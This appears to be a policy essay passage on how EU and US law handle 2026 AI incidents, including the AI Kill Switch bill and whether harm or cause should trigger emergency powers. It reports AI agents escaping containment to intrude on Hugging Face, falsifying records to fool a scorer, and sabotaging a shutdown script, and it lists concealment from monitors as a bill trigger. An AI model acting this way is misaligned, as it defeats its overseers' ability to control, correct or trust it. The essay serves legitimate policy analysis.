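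In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's incidents. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). This first round of requests to leading developers covered, among other topics, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies, so there was no formal investigation at that point.

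The main legal obstacle is that both companies were testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI blames, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing by a developer to gather data outside the laboratory. OpenAI's testing does not seem to fit that definition, because although its agents reached the real internet, OpenAI had tried to contain them.

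The Commission has better arguments. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the intrusion, and an exemption for unreleased models fits it poorly if OpenAI had already put it on the market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. No court has ruled on any of this. An exemption for testing makes most sense when the test affects nobody else, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in one.

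### American law and the Kill Switch bill

California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents", which their laws define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that the July intrusion might not qualify. Three of the four categories require actual harm such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. According to GovAI, California officials have since said the incident fell below the state's threshold.

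The fourth category requires the evidence that is hardest to get, and a developer may not have it before the reporting deadline. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so the 15 days would have ended on 4 August. The outside investigators didn't find the agents' efforts to falsify their records until the middle of August, and it is still debatable whether fooling an automated scorer amounts to deceiving the developer. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce this kind of information, so the law shouldn't require it before a company has to report. They are right, particularly because the reports require little more than a date and a short summary.

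No federal standard for public incident reporting fills the gap. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House's AI framework lacked one. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

The most ambitious federal proposal is U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to stop their most powerful models, and let the homeland security secretary order them to do so after a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

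- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- conduct that its developer or operator did not intend causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage;
- a model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control.

Officials could check some triggers on the list quickly, such as the number of deaths, but others might take weeks. METR and Redwood needed three visits to examine whether a model hid an "intention". The list is also unclear about misuse. If a spy used a rented model to poison a city's water, the spy would have intended the result but the developer would not, and the bill doesn't specify whether the spy counts as the operator.

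The bill excludes all four if they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the sponsors can't have written the exemption with that case in mind. Still, the exemption seems to exclude the incident they cited as a reason for the bill. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would no doubt rely on that phrase.

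The bill's prospects are uncertain. Lawmakers had not agreed on a federal AI framework when Lieu introduced the bill, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). On 6 August, Lieu was still calling for Congress to pass it, in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

| Rule | Trigger | Is testing exempt? | Status |
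|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting, high-risk systems | Harm, with at least a likely link to the system | Mostly, before release | Planned for August 2026; the Commission later proposed delaying the main high-risk rules |
| EU reporting, most powerful models | Harm, of unclear severity | Disputed | In force |
| Commission investigation | A developer's suspected breach of its duties | Disputed | Information requests sent in October; formal cases reported as possible in December or January |
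| California, New York and Illinois | Mostly harm; otherwise deceptive behaviour | Only tests designed to elicit the deception, under the deception category | Enacted |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Harm, behaviour or an unintended goal | Yes | Introduced on 23 July; not passed as of 6 August |

### Should harm or cause trigger emergency powers?

People can apply a rule triggered by harm in the middle of a crisis. A duty officer can tell whether a hospital has water without reading a transcript. Such a rule also gives nobody a reason to argue about the label, whereas Merck's insurers tried to avoid paying by calling NotPetya an act of war.

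Harm often comes too late to be a good legal trigger. OpenAI's staff saw agents getting around their limits in May and June, but a law triggered only by deaths or a billion dollars in damage would not have applied. A stolen copy of a powerful model may hurt nobody for months, by which time it may be impossible to recover.

A law could fill part of this gap by requiring a report when a model does something observable, such as leaving its test environment, using credentials that nobody gave it or interfering with a shutdown. Palisade and its critics could disagree about why o3 sabotaged a shutdown script, but not about whether it did. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a broader test. Before publishing a model, a developer would have to argue in writing that it does not threaten national security, and would then have 24 hours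 to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument. An escape would weaken the claim that the model can't escape, whatever the model's motive. The proposal covers only publicly deployed models, so it would have to be extended to cover a case like July's.

The best argument for requiring a named cause is that it limits what officials can do with emergency powers. Under the Kill Switch bill, a company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It could ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime, and the request would count as refused if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The bill sets no end date for an order. An official might use this power against a company that had annoyed the government, with an ordinary bug as the excuse. This fear has some basis, since the Commerce Department used export controls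 in June to block access to new Anthropic models for a time, without any kill-switch law.

Making a power depend on the cause of an incident is a weak safeguard if the official who wants the power also decides what the cause was. It may even do harm by giving that official a reason to declare an attack before the evidence supports it. An expiry date on the power and a quick independent review would restrain the official without requiring anyone to know the cause early in the crisis.

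Laws should require more knowledge of the cause before officials use more drastic or less reversible powers. Reporting an incident and preserving its records take little effort, so harm or suspicious behaviour should be enough to require them. A government could order a brief shutdown on evidence of serious danger, provided that it weighed the loss of the services that would stop. Prosecution, heavy fines and retaliation can usually wait, and they should require proof of who was responsible and, where the offence depends on intent, proof of intent. A shutdown order could lapse after three days unless an independent reviewer renewed it. To get it renewed, officials would have to present what they had learned about the cause, and the company could dispute it.
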